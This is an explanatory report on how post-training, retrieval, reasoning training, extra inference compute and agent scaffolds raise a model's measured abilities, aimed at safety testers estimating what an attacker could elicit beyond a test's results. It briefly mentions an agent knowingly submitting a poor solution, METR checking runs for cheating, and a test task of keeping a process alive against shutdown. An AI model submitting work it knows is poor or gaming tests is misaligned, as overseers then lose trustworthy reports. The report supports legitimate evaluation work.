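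Whether the verifier saves compute overall depends on how many questions someone wants answered. *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (2025) estimates that a model uses two operations per parameter for each token it generates, compared with six per token in training. If solutions are about 200 tokens long, generating and rating 100 of them with a 6.7-billion-parameter model takes about 5 × 10¹⁴ operations. One answer from the 175-billion-parameter model takes about 7 × 10¹³, but training that model took about 3 × 10²³ more operations than training the small one. The large model therefore uses less compute in total only after about 650 million answers. For an attacker with a handful of questions, the small model with a verifier takes far less compute.

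AlphaCode, a system for programming contests, generated thousands of candidate programs for each problem, discarded those that failed the example tests, and submitted ten of the rest. It solved a problem if any of the ten worked. Its developers then made six additions. Five change how the model is trained and only the last affects which programs are submitted, although the survey describes all six as selection methods. The last addition runs the surviving programs on extra test inputs, groups those that behave alike, and submits one program from each of the ten largest groups to avoid wasting submissions on near-copies.

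With 1,000 candidates per problem, the model with about a billion parameters improved from solving 6.7% of problems to 12.2%. Almost all of that improvement came from two changes to training. The grouping step changed the score from 12.4% to 12.2%, so it didn't help at this number of candidates. The gain of about 6.5 is based on a model with roughly 300 million parameters, which solved 7.5% of problems with all the additions, slightly more than the plain billion-parameter model. Most of that gain comes from the fine-tuning.

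Generating more candidates produced a much larger gain. With all the additions in place, the 300-million-parameter model with a million candidates beat a 9-billion-parameter model with 1,000 candidates, a compute-equivalent gain of more than 100. However, this took 1,000 times as much compute per problem, and few tasks outside programming have tests that filter out wrong answers so easily.

### Fine-tuning

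The models that learned from their own programming puzzles had a Python interpreter to check the solutions. Training on a million such puzzles improved the smallest model, which had 125 million parameters, more than making it about 22 times larger, at 2.7 billion parameters, would have. The measure was generous, since a model counted as solving a puzzle if any of 100 attempts succeeded, and the baseline had no extra training in programming.

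Checking the solutions with an interpreter made a large difference because it added information that the models did not have. In a separate test, the developers trained a smaller model on a larger model's solutions. The smaller model's score rose from 7.5% to 21.5% with unchecked solutions and to 38.2% with checked ones.

Orca's developers had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 answer a large and varied set of questions with detailed explanations, then trained a 13-billion-parameter model to imitate the answers. Orca roughly matched ChatGPT on a broad range of tests. ChatGPT's compute is unknown, so Davidson and colleagues put it at about 10 times Orca's, a midpoint between 4 and 24 times. This technique cannot improve the strongest existing model, because it needs a better model as the teacher. Minerva's cleaned data, by contrast, improved models as large as any at the time, using about a tenth of the original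 training compute.

InstructGPT has the largest gain in the survey. *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (Ouyang et al.) reports that people preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. OpenAI first trained GPT-3 on about 13,000 examples of people carrying out instructions well. It then collected human comparisons of the model's answers, trained a reward model to predict which answer people would prefer, and used the reward model to train the language model further. GPT-3 had originally learned to continue a text, so it might respond to a question with more questions. The extra training taught it to treat the text as a request.

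That comparison alone supports a gain of at least 135. In the survey, training on examples helped more than making the model 30 times larger, and training on preferences then helped more than making it 130 times larger. The survey multiplies the two to get 3,900. A footnote to the same figure multiplies 4 by 130 and gets 520. Nobody has trained a plain model that could show which estimate is closer, and the product is valid only if each gain keeps its full size when combined with the other, which Davidson and colleagues doubt.

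Human preference also favours the technique as a measure, because it is what the second stage of training aimed to improve. Scaling alone did very little for it. Giving GPT-3 a good prompt raised people's preference for its answers more than a 130-fold increase in size did. On three other benchmarks, including TruthfulQA, the small InstructGPT model beat the large GPT-3, for a gain above 130. There was no gain on many standard language benchmarks, and Ouyang et al. mention slight losses.

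### What the techniques cost, and how much they vary

Most of the gains in the table exceed a factor of 5, and a summary by Davidson and colleagues for the research organisation Epoch AI gives a typical range of 5 to 30. Fine-tuning usually took less than 1% of the original training compute, and sometimes less than 0.01%. The survey puts the compute for training GPT-4 at around $50 million, of which 1% is $500,000 and 0.01% is $5,000. Many more people can afford these amounts than the full cost of training a frontier model. Larger gains tended to cost more, either in fine-tuning or in use.

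The 1% rule has exceptions even within the table, including retrieval, Orca and Minerva. InstructGPT is probably another. The survey estimates from token counts that InstructGPT's fine-tuning took 0.31% as much compute as pre-training. *Large Language Models* (2026) repeats OpenAI's compute figures in petaflop/s-days (10¹⁵ operations a second for a day), which are 4.9 for training on examples and 60 for training on preferences, against 3,640 for GPT-3's pre-training. The total for fine-tuning is therefore 1.8% of pre-training compute, nearly six times the survey's estimate.

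The rule is now out of date for leading developers. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* notes that OpenAI put its effort for GPT-5 into scaling up post-training on a smaller model. The low figures are still a fair guide to what an outsider might spend on improving a model someone else trained.

A single technique can give very different gains on different tasks. Toolformer's gain was above 20 on arithmetic but about 1 on translation. Gains from retrieval ranged from 1 to above 43, and those from InstructGPT ranged from no gain to hundreds or thousands. Gains vary as much within techniques as between them, so the typical range of 5 to 30 is a poor guide to any particular test, especially one unlike the school mathematics, short programs and general-knowledge questions that make up most of the published results.

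### Estimates since 2023

In February 2026, Epoch AI found only three available estimates of the gains from post-training: the 2023 survey, Epoch AI's own estimate for early reasoning models, and a figure of 3 times per year from Anthropic's safety policy. Anthropic called its figure informal and did not explain it. In *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements*, Eli and Joel tried to predict how the survey's gains would grow, but they describe their write-up as context for planned experiments and say it contains a lot of guesswork.

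Forecasters have still used the older numbers. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that effective compute grew between 100,000-fold and a million-fold from GPT-2 to GPT-4, or closer to ten million-fold with post-training enhancements. This implies that the enhancements contributed a factor of roughly 10 to 100 over about four years. The paper also notes that nearly all the enhancements studied date from 2022 and 2023, a short period from which to extrapolate.

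The best later measurement, in *Reusing Pre-Training Data at Test Time is a Compute Multiplier*, concerns retrieval. Fang, Voice and colleagues (2025) trained five models of one family, from 6.4 billion to 77.8 billion parameters, with model size and training text in roughly compute-optimal proportion. They then let each model search its own training text. They fitted an S-shaped curve to the models' scores without retrieval on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of school and university subjects, and used the curve to estimate the gains from retrieval.

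| Training compute (FLOP) | Plain score | With retrieval | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 × 10²¹ | 48.7% | 60.6% | 5.3 |
| 1.9 × 10²² | 60.2% | 69.4% | 7.2 |
| 7.0 × 10²² | 66.2% | 74.1% | 4.7 |
| 1.7 × 10²³ | 71.1% | 77.8% | 4.2 |
| 7.3 × 10²³ | 76.3% | 81.9% | 2.9 |

The average is just under 5, at the bottom of the old typical range, and the gain falls steadily after the second model. The largest model here used a little over twice GPT-3's training compute, far less than current frontier models, whose gain on this test may be smaller still. Removing passages that overlapped with the test barely changed the MMLU results, so the gains do not come from copied test questions. They vary by subject, averaging 6.2 for science and mathematics and 2.5 for the humanities, which is surprising if retrieval works mainly as a memory for facts. Fang and colleagues suggest that the extra text may also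 give the model more room to process a question.

Fang and colleagues applied the same curve to Llama 3.1 8B, a public model from Meta. A majority vote over several answers was worth 2.1 times the training compute, and retrieval with a second model to sort the passages was worth 3.6 times. Everything together was worth about 11 times. These estimates are rougher than those in the table because the curve comes from a different family of models, although Fang and colleagues argue that they are lower bounds.

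Their results on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, show that the gain from a tool depends heavily on its quality. Retrieval raised Llama's score from 1.5% to 74.0%. When they limited the search to Wikipedia, two copies from the same month gave scores of 59.1% and 69.0%. The better copy kept the tables and information boxes that ordinary text extraction tends to lose. A tester who had used the other copy would have measured a score about ten points lower, with no sign that anything was wrong.

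*Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* offers another way to put prompting in compute terms. It tested checkpoints of one 32-billion-parameter model from different points in training, and prompted them to reconsider their answers by adding "Wait," to their output. Checkpoints with less training needed more inference compute to solve the same number of math questions. Plotting training compute against inference compute for a fixed score gives the exchange rate between them directly, but only for scores the weaker checkpoint can reach.

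Later work on agents reports gains in points or as multiples of a score, which are easy to confuse with multiples of compute. For example, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* cites an improvement of "up to 20x" on CyberSecEval 2. That figure is the ratio of two success rates in the Naptime results, 100% and 5%, and is unrelated to the gains above 20 in the survey.

*From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) collects results on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software repairs. GPT-4o solved 23.2% of the tasks in one scaffold and 38.8% in another. Within a single scaffold, replacing Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the later Claude Opus 4 raised the score from 49.0% to 73.2%. Changing the scaffold therefore gained about two-thirds as many points as changing the model generation, at least for a model of GPT-4o's strength. Converting this comparison into a compute multiple would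 require the training compute of the Claude models, which Anthropic does not publish. Newer Claude models also differ from older ones in much more than compute.

The evidence conflicts on whether gains from scaffolds shrink as models improve, as the gain from retrieval does. *Beyond the Model* (2026) finds that elaborate scaffolds help weaker models more on software repairs. The strongest DeepSeek model it tested scored 34.3% in a full commercial-style scaffold and 33.7% in a minimal one. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026) reports that hand-designed structure, such as search trees or a separate planner, often makes strong agents worse at machine-learning work than a plain coding session. It attributes this to developers now training models directly on such work, so that training provides what the scaffold used to.

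By contrast, *Harness Leverage Across Model Size* (Wang and Huang, 2026) cites a comparison of three scaffolds on GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants, in which the scaffold changed a model's score by up to 28 points. The researchers had predicted that better models would depend less on the scaffold, but the most capable model gained the most on the harder questions.

Wang and Huang ran five scaffolds on four small models, from 0.75 billion to 4.7 billion parameters, and also could not settle whether the benefit of scaffolding rises or falls with model size, because the answer depends on which scaffolds one compares. One scaffold required a reply format that none of the models could keep to, so its score stayed near the minimum and the gap between it and the others widened as the models grew. The two best scaffolds both had perfect scores on eight of the 18 tasks, which narrowed the gap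 between them.

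## Gains from reasoning training and longer thinking

The largest change in post-training since the 2023 survey is reasoning training, which teaches a model to work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI introduced the first such model, o1, in September 2024. Chain-of-thought prompting had already improved answers by getting models to write out intermediate steps, but training can also improve the steps themselves.

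Reasoning training relies mainly on reinforcement learning. The developer supplies problems whose answers a program can check, such as competition mathematics or code with tests. The model writes many chains of thought for each problem, and the training makes those that ended in a correct answer more likely. Chains in which the model breaks a problem into parts, or spots an error and starts again, tend to succeed more, so they become more common even if nobody writes examples of them. The improvement can continue for a long time. Microsoft AI (2026) designed the reinforcement learning for its MAI-Thinking-1 model to produce log-linear gains over many thousands of steps.

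Reasoning training improves a model's answers at the same length and also lets it make good use of much longer chains of thought. For the early reasoning models, this training probably took less than 20% of the compute used to train the original model, according to Epoch AI. Longer answers require more compute every time someone uses the model, since they can take ten or more times as many tokens.

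### Epoch AI's estimate

The gain of about 9 for o1, mentioned earlier, comes from a 2025 estimate by Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI. They fitted their S-shaped curve to OpenAI's GPT models and treated GPT-4o as o1's non-reasoning counterpart. The figure is for o1 at high effort on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level multiple-choice science questions. They repeated the calculation on two mathematics tests, MATH level 5 and OTIS Mock AIME, and for other OpenAI reasoning models, including o3.

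Their other pair came from Anthropic. Claude 3.7 Sonnet can answer with or without "extended thinking", and Anthropic described the version without it as an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Ho and Berg therefore assumed that 3.7 Sonnet was the October 2024 version of 3.5 Sonnet with some reasoning training added. The gains were broadly similar to those for the GPT models, between 1 and 100 with a central value of about 10.

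That range reflects real differences between tests as well as poor data. With a thinking budget of 64,000 tokens, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's gain was four times as large on Mock AIME as on GPQA Diamond. Even within mathematics there is no single gain, because the GPT models gained more on Mock AIME than on MATH, while the Claude models gained more on MATH.

A compute-equivalent gain of 10 is well within the range for older enhancements, but reasoning training helps on more kinds of task. Epoch AI compared the average scores of reasoning and non-reasoning models on every benchmark for which it had both. About a tenth of the benchmarks showed essentially no improvement, including a creative writing test and GeoBench, which tests whether models can identify where a photograph was taken. On most of the others, scores rose by more than 5 percentage points.

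One explanation is that stories are hard to grade automatically, so they provide a weak training signal. But reasoning models also beat GPT-4.5 on AidanBench, a test of creative, open-ended answers, even though GPT-4.5 writes well and was probably trained with more compute.

The type of work a task requires may be a better guide. Wani, Dholakia and Ellison (2026), in *The Reasoning Tax*, analysed 151 runs on seven benchmarks and divided the points gained from reasoning by the factor by which token use grew. Competition mathematics had the best return on average, and programming also did well. MMLU-Pro, which mostly tests knowledge, had a low return, since longer thinking can't reliably recover a fact the model never learned. GPQA Diamond also had a low return, despite the gain of 9 for o1. Plain models had become much better at it by 2026, which left less room for improvement.

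### Reasons for caution

Matching each reasoning model to a baseline without reasoning training is partly guesswork. OpenAI may have built o3 from GPT-4.1 instead of GPT-4o, in which case a comparison with GPT-4o also counts the improvement between those two models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet may also differ from its baseline in more than reasoning training. V3, the obvious baseline for DeepSeek's reasoning model R1, is contaminated because it learned partly from an earlier version of R1.

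Progress in pre-training also biases the estimated gain downward. Newer plain models have better training methods as well as more compute, but the curve is fitted as if compute explained all of their improvement. This makes the curve too steep, so it understates how much extra compute a plain model would need to match the reasoning model's score. The curve was also fitted to few models, some of which may have been trained on the test questions. Ho and Berg call the estimates highly uncertain.

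The choice of benchmarks probably makes reasoning look more useful than it is in general. Most benchmarks have short answers that a program can check, and reasoning training uses the same kind of problem. An average over benchmarks is therefore weak evidence of how much reasoning helps with work such as planning a business or judging an argument. The bias is less reassuring for safety tests, because hacking and programming also give clear feedback.

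Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* provides some evidence of these gains from trends over time. On three of four measures, reasoning models showed a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as non-reasoning models. The fourth, based on a coding benchmark that allows only five attempts to submit working code, showed no acceleration. But heavier reinforcement learning and greater use of inference compute arrived within the same few months, so the trends cannot separate their effects.

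### Better training or more thinking

A tester needs to know how much of the gain depends on thinking time, because the tester controls how long the model may think, while reasoning training is already in the finished model. Ho and Berg could separate the two for Claude 3.7 Sonnet because the same model runs with or without extended thinking. They divided its gain over 3.5 Sonnet with extended thinking by its gain without, and found that training and thinking time contributed about equally. Since the contributions multiply, an even split of a gain of 10 means a factor of about 3.2 from each.

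Some of the gain attributed to training came from longer answers, because 3.7 Sonnet wrote two to three times as many tokens as 3.5 Sonnet even without extended thinking. Extended thinking multiplied token use by another factor of 10 to 20, depending on the thinking budget. A smaller budget would have reduced both the total gain and the share due to thinking.

Toby Ord, in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (2025), tried to correct for this with the same data. He drew a line through 3.7 Sonnet's scores at different token counts and used it to estimate the model's score with the same number of tokens as 3.5 Sonnet. He attributed the improvement from 3.5 Sonnet's score to this estimate to training, and the rest to longer thinking.

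| Benchmark | Points from training | Points from longer thinking | Share from thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 4 | 45 | 92% |

These shares are in percentage points, so they do not directly contradict an even split in compute. On an S-shaped curve, a rise from 2% to 6% takes about as much compute as a rise from 50% to 76%. Ord acknowledges that a straight line fits badly near the ends of the scale, but training still contributed the smaller share with every S-shaped curve he tried.

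His correction for answer length is convincing, and longer thinking probably accounts for more than half of the gain. But the gains from training and longer thinking depend on each other, because the training taught the model to use chains of thought up to 30 times as long. Allowing more tokens is not enough to get the gain from longer thinking in a model without reasoning training.

For a model that already reasons, a tester who allows plenty of thinking has captured most of the gain of 10 and should not add it again. For a non-reasoning model with public weights, the whole gain may still be available to anyone who can do the training. *Scale or Reason?* (Boizard, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues, 2025) shows how an outsider might do this without reinforcement learning. The researchers had one large model answer the same prompts with its reasoning mode on and off, then trained small models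 on one set of answers or the other. On open-ended mathematics, a 3-billion-parameter model trained on the reasoning answers scored 55.4%, while a 14-billion-parameter model trained on the plain answers scored 53.6%. If pre-training compute was proportional to model size, the gain from reasoning was at least 4.7.

Small models did not always benefit from reasoning training. After training on mathematical reasoning, the smallest model, with 0.5 billion parameters, scored 23.6 points lower on general open-ended tasks than it did after training on plain answers to the same problems. Reasoning also made answers 7 to 15 times longer. When Boizard and colleagues compared models that used equal compute, a larger model trained on plain answers usually did as well as a smaller reasoning model or better, except on open-ended tasks at 7 billion parameters and above. That comparison is useful to a company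 choosing what to deploy, but the comparison at equal size is more relevant to an elicitation gap, because an attacker who has only the smaller model cannot swap it for a larger one.

### Exchanging inference compute for training compute

In 2023, before the first reasoning models, Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson studied several ways to trade training compute and inference compute for each other, including chain of thought, tree search and generating many answers. The tradeoff varied too much for a precise general figure, but Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* quotes their rule of thumb that each technique can save about a factor of 10 in one kind of compute. This requires increasing the other kind by somewhat more than a factor of 10.

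In their AlphaCode example, cutting training compute by a factor of 10 took about 30 times as much inference compute. For tasks whose answers are easy to check, they thought a million times as much inference compute could make up for a 1,000-fold cut in training compute. Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, also by Ord, summarises such work as showing that ten times the inference compute often helps as much as 3 to 10 times the pre-training compute.

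Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, grouped published test runs by training compute and tokens used, then averaged the ten best scores in each group. To score 70% on GPQA Diamond, models with about a tenth of the training compute needed 1.6 million tokens instead of 111,300. He describes this increase as 1.4 orders of magnitude (a factor of 25), but the token counts differ by a factor of 14, or about 1.2 orders of magnitude.

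The table converts these estimates to a common form. The Claude row assumes Ho and Berg's even split.

| Estimate | Increase in inference | Equivalent increase in training compute | Training equivalent of 10 times the inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Villalobos and Atkinson, AlphaCode | about 30 | 10 | about 4.6 |
| Villalobos and Atkinson, cheap checks | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | about 3.2 |
| Forethought | 10 | 3 to 10 | 3 to 10 |
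| Epoch AI, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10 to 20 | about 3.2 | 2.4 to 3.2 |
| Ruiloba Portilla, GPQA Diamond | 14 | 10 | about 7 |

The agreement is closer than the quality of the data justifies. The last row compares different models, and those with more training compute may also have had better training methods. It also counts tokens instead of operations. A model with a tenth of the training compute is usually smaller, so each of its tokens takes fewer operations. In a compute-optimal family, size grows roughly with the square root of training compute, so the smaller model would have about 3.2 times fewer parameters, and 14.4 times the tokens would take only about 4.5 times the operations. This matters when comparing total compute, but it makes little difference to a tester with one fixed model, for which ten times the tokens takes roughly ten times the compute.

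Ruiloba Portilla found that, in every release period, scores stopped rising beyond some number of tokens, although that number has generally grown over time. The exchange rate can also depend on the model's size. OpenAI trained gpt-oss-120b with about nine times as much compute as gpt-oss-20b. On SciCode, a scientific programming benchmark, the larger model gained about five times as many points from the same proportional increase in tokens, but on tau2-bench the smaller one gained more. An exchange rate measured on a small model could therefore be far too low for a large one on difficult work.

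Repeated attempts follow a different pattern from longer thinking. If a model solves a task with probability p, the chance that at least one of k independent attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^k. Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026) point out in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* that putting a benchmark's average score into this formula overestimates the success rate. Suppose a model always solves half of the tasks and never solves the other half. The formula predicts 99.9% after ten attempts, but the real score stays at 50%.

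Roberts and colleagues also worked out how to divide compute between training and repeated attempts. They studied over 100 models, some their own and some from another team, each with fewer than a billion parameters. They found that someone who plans to take many samples should train a smaller model on much more text than the usual compute-optimal rule recommends. Developers already do this to make their models cheaper to run. The compute-equivalent gain assumes compute-optimal training, and this practice weakens that assumption, because two models with the same training compute may differ in how much of it went into making them cheaper to run.

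Adding reinforcement learning seems to improve performance less efficiently than adding inference compute. *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (Ord, 2025) draws on OpenAI's published charts, in which 100 times as much inference compute raised o1's score on a mathematics competition from about 20% to 80%, while 100 times as much reinforcement learning raised it from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, a rise from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning. *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (Epoch AI, 2026) replies that this estimate rests on a few points from charts without full scales, and that a better training algorithm can more than double the slope of the reinforcement learning trend.

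The same article shows how quickly the number of tokens needed to reach a given score falls. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to score about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million that December. Some of that progress comes from new models and doesn't help someone using an old one. Cheaper hardware and more efficient software do help that person, so an amount of thinking that only a rich attacker can afford when a model is released may be affordable to many others a year or two later.

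### One budget gives one point on a curve

A test with a single thinking budget measures one point on the curve of score against inference compute. AISI's *More compute, more capability* concludes that if the curve is still rising when the test stops, the score is a lower bound on what the model can do. If a tester stops a model at 10,000 tokens per question and an attacker can use 100,000, then by the exchange rates above, that limit alone could hide a gain equivalent to roughly 3 to 10 times the training compute, unless the curve flattens before 100,000 tokens.

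Whether the gains from more tokens flatten depends on the test. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested six models with far more tokens than usual and let them submit answers repeatedly. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, raising the budget from the usual 64,000 tokens to 5 million added 11.9 points on average. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, raising it from the usual 16,000 tokens to 10 million added only 0.3 points.

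The 11.9-point figure combines two conditions. The models gained 15.5 points when the software told them whether each answer was right and 8.3 when it did not. Even the lower figure counts a question as solved if any submission was correct, so it overstates the gain for a user who cannot check the answers.

McFadyen and colleagues also give a simple check for whether a curve has flattened. The tester subtracts the score at half the maximum budget from the score at the full budget, then divides the difference by log₁₀ 2 (about 0.30). This gives the number of points that a tenfold increase in tokens would add at the current rate. For example, a model that scores 38.5% at half the budget and 40% at the full budget is still gaining about 5 points per tenfold increase. They treat anything under 1 point as weak growth. A flat curve applies only to the set-up tested, because other tools or a different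 way of spending the tokens might raise the score further.

The highest effort setting is not always the best choice. In Wani and colleagues' data, raising GPT-5.5 from high to extra-high effort added only 0.3 points on GPQA Diamond and, judging by their efficiency scores, took about 1.7 times as many tokens. For some models, more thinking lowered the score. Testers looking for a model's best performance should therefore try several settings. Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities similarly uses each model's highest score on a benchmark across effort settings. This is a sensible way to measure the upper end of a model's ability, but readers still need to know which setting produced the score.

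A label such as "high effort" is too vague for estimating compute because its meaning differs between models. A limit of 64,000 tokens is more specific, but it does not show how many tokens the model used. A useful report gives the limit, the average number of tokens used, the number of attempts and any feedback the model received. It should also include scores at two or more budgets, since a single score cannot show whether the model had stopped improving as the budget grew.

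## Measuring the gap by experiment with AI agents

Most of the multiples so far come from scores that researchers published for other purposes. A tester can also measure an elicitation gap directly by rerunning the same model on the same tasks with a different scaffold or token budget. This suits agents (models that use tools to work through a task in many steps) because most agent scaffolds have no published compute-equivalent gain. The results are usually in percentage points, task lengths or costs, and converting them into compute requires further assumptions.

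### METR's experiment with GPT-4

METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research) is a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. It advises testers to leave a safety margin for later enhancements, and in March 2024 it published an experiment on how much capability a modest further effort could add. The models date from 2023 and are far behind current ones, so the numbers are outdated, but the design is still useful because METR measured the effects of a developer's post-training, METR's own scaffolding and a change of model on the same set of tasks.

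METR built four scaffolds, each more elaborate than the last:

- The basic scaffold gave the model a short prompt and two tools, for running Bash commands and Python code.
- The chat scaffold used OpenAI's own message format and its built-in method for calling tools.
- The "all tools" scaffold added tools for structured reasoning, file editing, web browsing and images, with adjusted prompts and fewer ways for a run to break.
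- The final scaffold had the model propose eight possible actions at every step. A reward model, trained on 8,947 human ratings of actions, picked one.

METR first ran three versions of GPT-4 in the basic scaffold: the base model, which had only been pre-trained; the March 2023 release; and the June 2023 update. It then kept the June version and moved up through the other three scaffolds. It left out GPT-4 Turbo because OpenAI had probably built it on a different base model, so a higher score could have come from better pre-training. METR also ran GPT-3.5 Turbo in all four scaffolds.

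The 195 tasks fell into 12 families. Some were practical, such as repairing a faulty server, building a small web service, or keeping a process alive while another program tried to shut it down. Others resembled exam questions, including 49 from GAIA and 50 from GPQA, and the agents could research these on the web. METR had not used any of the tasks to develop its agents. Question-answering and reasoning made up 61% of the final score's weight and cybersecurity only 2%, so the score is a weak measure of hacking ability.

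METR let each agent use up to 500,000 tokens per task, which it intended to be at least ten times what an efficient solution would need. It did not tell the agents about the limit, so it could work out afterwards how they would have scored with a smaller one. Success rates had levelled off by 500,000 tokens.

In the basic scaffold, the GPT-4 base model completed 5% of the tasks and the June 2023 version completed 30%. METR reports a 26-point improvement, presumably calculated from unrounded scores. Switching from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4 in the most elaborate scaffold made about the same difference. METR's own prompts, tools and reward model raised the June version's score from 30% to 38%, an increase that was not statistically significant.

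Extra software did not always help. AutoGPT and a version of ReAct did noticeably worse than METR's basic agent with the same model, even after METR adapted them to its tests.

Anyone who tested the released GPT-4 in 2023 already had OpenAI's 26-point gain. For a tester using the basic scaffold, the best estimate of the remaining gap was METR's 8 points plus whatever METR failed to find. A tester with only the base model would have missed about 33 points.

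### Why the results may be too high or too low

METR gives two reasons why its estimates may be too high. First, it chose tasks that it expected to be of suitable difficulty for these agents, and it included some families only after an agent based on GPT-4 Turbo had succeeded on at least one task. Differences between agents look larger on such a set than they would on tasks with a wider spread of difficulty. Second, METR spent only a day or two on prompting the base model, which could probably have scored above 5%. A higher base score would shrink the 26-point gain attributed to OpenAI but not the 8-point gain attributed to METR.

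It gives more reasons why the estimates may be too low:

- OpenAI had probably already trained GPT-4 on work similar to these tasks. Dangerous activities may be further from that training and leave more room for easy improvements.
- METR could fine-tune the model only through OpenAI's public service, which allowed one kind of training. Someone with the model's weights could have done more.
- METR skipped some obvious techniques, such as training the agent on human demonstrations.
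- It developed its scaffolds mainly for GPT-4 and then reused them for GPT-3.5 Turbo. With equal effort, GPT-3.5 Turbo might have scored higher, and METR's 8 points would then be a larger share of the gap between the two models.

The choice of tasks probably inflated both the 8 points and the 26, so it matters less when comparing them. Most of the reasons the gains might be underestimated apply directly to METR's own improvement, so a determined user could probably have added more than 8 points. METR expected that substantial room for improvement remained, but tentatively concluded that dramatic gains are hard to get from a model already competently trained as an agent.

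### Converting the result into compute

METR did not express its result as a multiple of compute, but the log-linear formula r^(d/D) gives a rough conversion. As in the LATS estimate, r is 10, the assumed ratio of GPT-4's training compute to GPT-3.5's. If that tenfold increase added D = 26 points and METR's work added d = 8, the compute-equivalent gain from METR's work is 10^(8/26), or about 2. On the same assumptions, the gain from OpenAI's post-training is about 10.

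The ratio of 10 is itself a guess. If GPT-4 took 30 times as much, METR's gain would be about 2.8.

The calculation also assumes that compute explains the whole difference between the two models, but OpenAI probably improved its data and training methods too. If compute added only 20 of the 26 points, METR's gain would be about 2.5.

The estimate also assumes that the difference between the two models is the same in every scaffold. Ideally, both would have been tested in the basic scaffold, but the 26-point difference comes from the most elaborate one. If that scaffold helped GPT-4 more than GPT-3.5 Turbo, the difference in the basic scaffold was smaller and METR's gain was larger.

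Finally, the formula assumes a straight line. With GPT-4 at 38% and a lead of about 26 points, GPT-3.5 Turbo must have scored around 12%. Moving from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4 therefore multiplied the odds of success by about 4.5, while OpenAI's post-training multiplied them by 8 and METR's work by 1.4. An S-shaped curve through the same scores gives a compute-equivalent gain of about 1.7 times for METR's work and about 25 times for OpenAI's post-training. METR's figure barely changes, but OpenAI's more than doubles because the base model's score was so close to zero.

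Sampling error matters more than any of these choices. The 30% and the 38% each have a margin of error of ±6 points. If the two errors are independent, the margin on the difference is √(6² + 6²), or about 8.5 points. METR's improvement then lies between roughly −0.5 and 16.5 points, and the gain between about 1 and 4.

The errors are probably not independent, because both agents attempted the same tasks and an unusually hard selection would have lowered both scores. A task-by-task comparison might therefore give a narrower range. But the range of 1 to 4 is too narrow in another respect, because it was calculated as if the 26 points and the factor of 10 were exact.

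### Specialised scaffolds and simple ones

METR now reports most of its results as time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives time horizons for models going back to 2019. METR usually runs the models in one of two general scaffolds, the simple ReAct or the more elaborate Triframe. In Triframe, one copy of the model gives strategic advice before each action, several copies propose actions, and others rate the proposals.

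Critics have doubted these measurements because AI companies put so much work into their own programming tools. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) tests that objection by comparing Claude Opus 4.5 in ReAct and in Anthropic's Claude Code, and GPT-5 in Triframe and in OpenAI's Codex.

Neither commercial tool was clearly better than the scaffold it was compared with. METR resampled its results many times to see how often each scaffold came out ahead. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples. Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5%, so it looked somewhat worse, but neither difference was statistically significant.

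A faulty connection between a tool and the test could also have produced this result. To check for this, METR read the records of runs on tasks where the commercial tools did much worse than its own scaffolds. In some cases, the scoring program had rejected correct answers because they contained spaces or line breaks, so METR rescored them. It also searched all the runs for cheating.

Judging from the records, the commercial tools may have had no advantage because companies design them mainly for a person who checks in on the work, whereas METR's agents work alone. In Codex, GPT-5 often ended a run by offering to do more if the user wanted, although there was no user. In one run in Claude Code, Opus 4.5 made a four-step plan, found at the last step that its solution was poor, and submitted it anyway.

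The experiment can't rule out a moderate difference. The 50.7% figure measures how often one scaffold did better, but not by how much. METR thinks that small changes, such as prompting Claude Code not to give up early, could produce moderate gains. OpenAI's version of GPT-5 trained for Codex might also use Codex much better. METR doubts that this would more than double the time horizon, but a doubling would still matter for a safety decision.

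The same disagreement appears in the comments on *We are likely in an AI overhang and this is bad*, a LessWrong post. One side argues that tools such as Claude Code and Cursor greatly improve a model's programming. The other side replies that Claude 4 Opus scored 67% on SWE-bench with only a command-line tool, against 74% in its better result, and that OpenAI's post-training dwarfed METR's own efforts. METR's newer experiment supports the reply, at least for two models on one set of tasks.

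Gundlach, Brown and colleagues found much larger effects. They used data from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which runs many models in more than one scaffold and records both accuracy and cost. Most of their comparisons are between a benchmark-specific scaffold and a general one in which the model takes every action by writing Python code. In the strongest cases, changing the scaffold gave the same accuracy for about a hundredth of the cost. After controlling for cost and benchmark, they found that the choice of scaffold explained more of the variation in scores than the choice of model.

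The effects also depended on the model. On ScienceAgentBench, a set of scientific programming tasks, the specialised scaffold consistently made models more accurate and cheaper to run. On GAIA, it improved some models and made others worse or more expensive. A tester therefore can't assume that a scaffold will help one model as much as it helped another.

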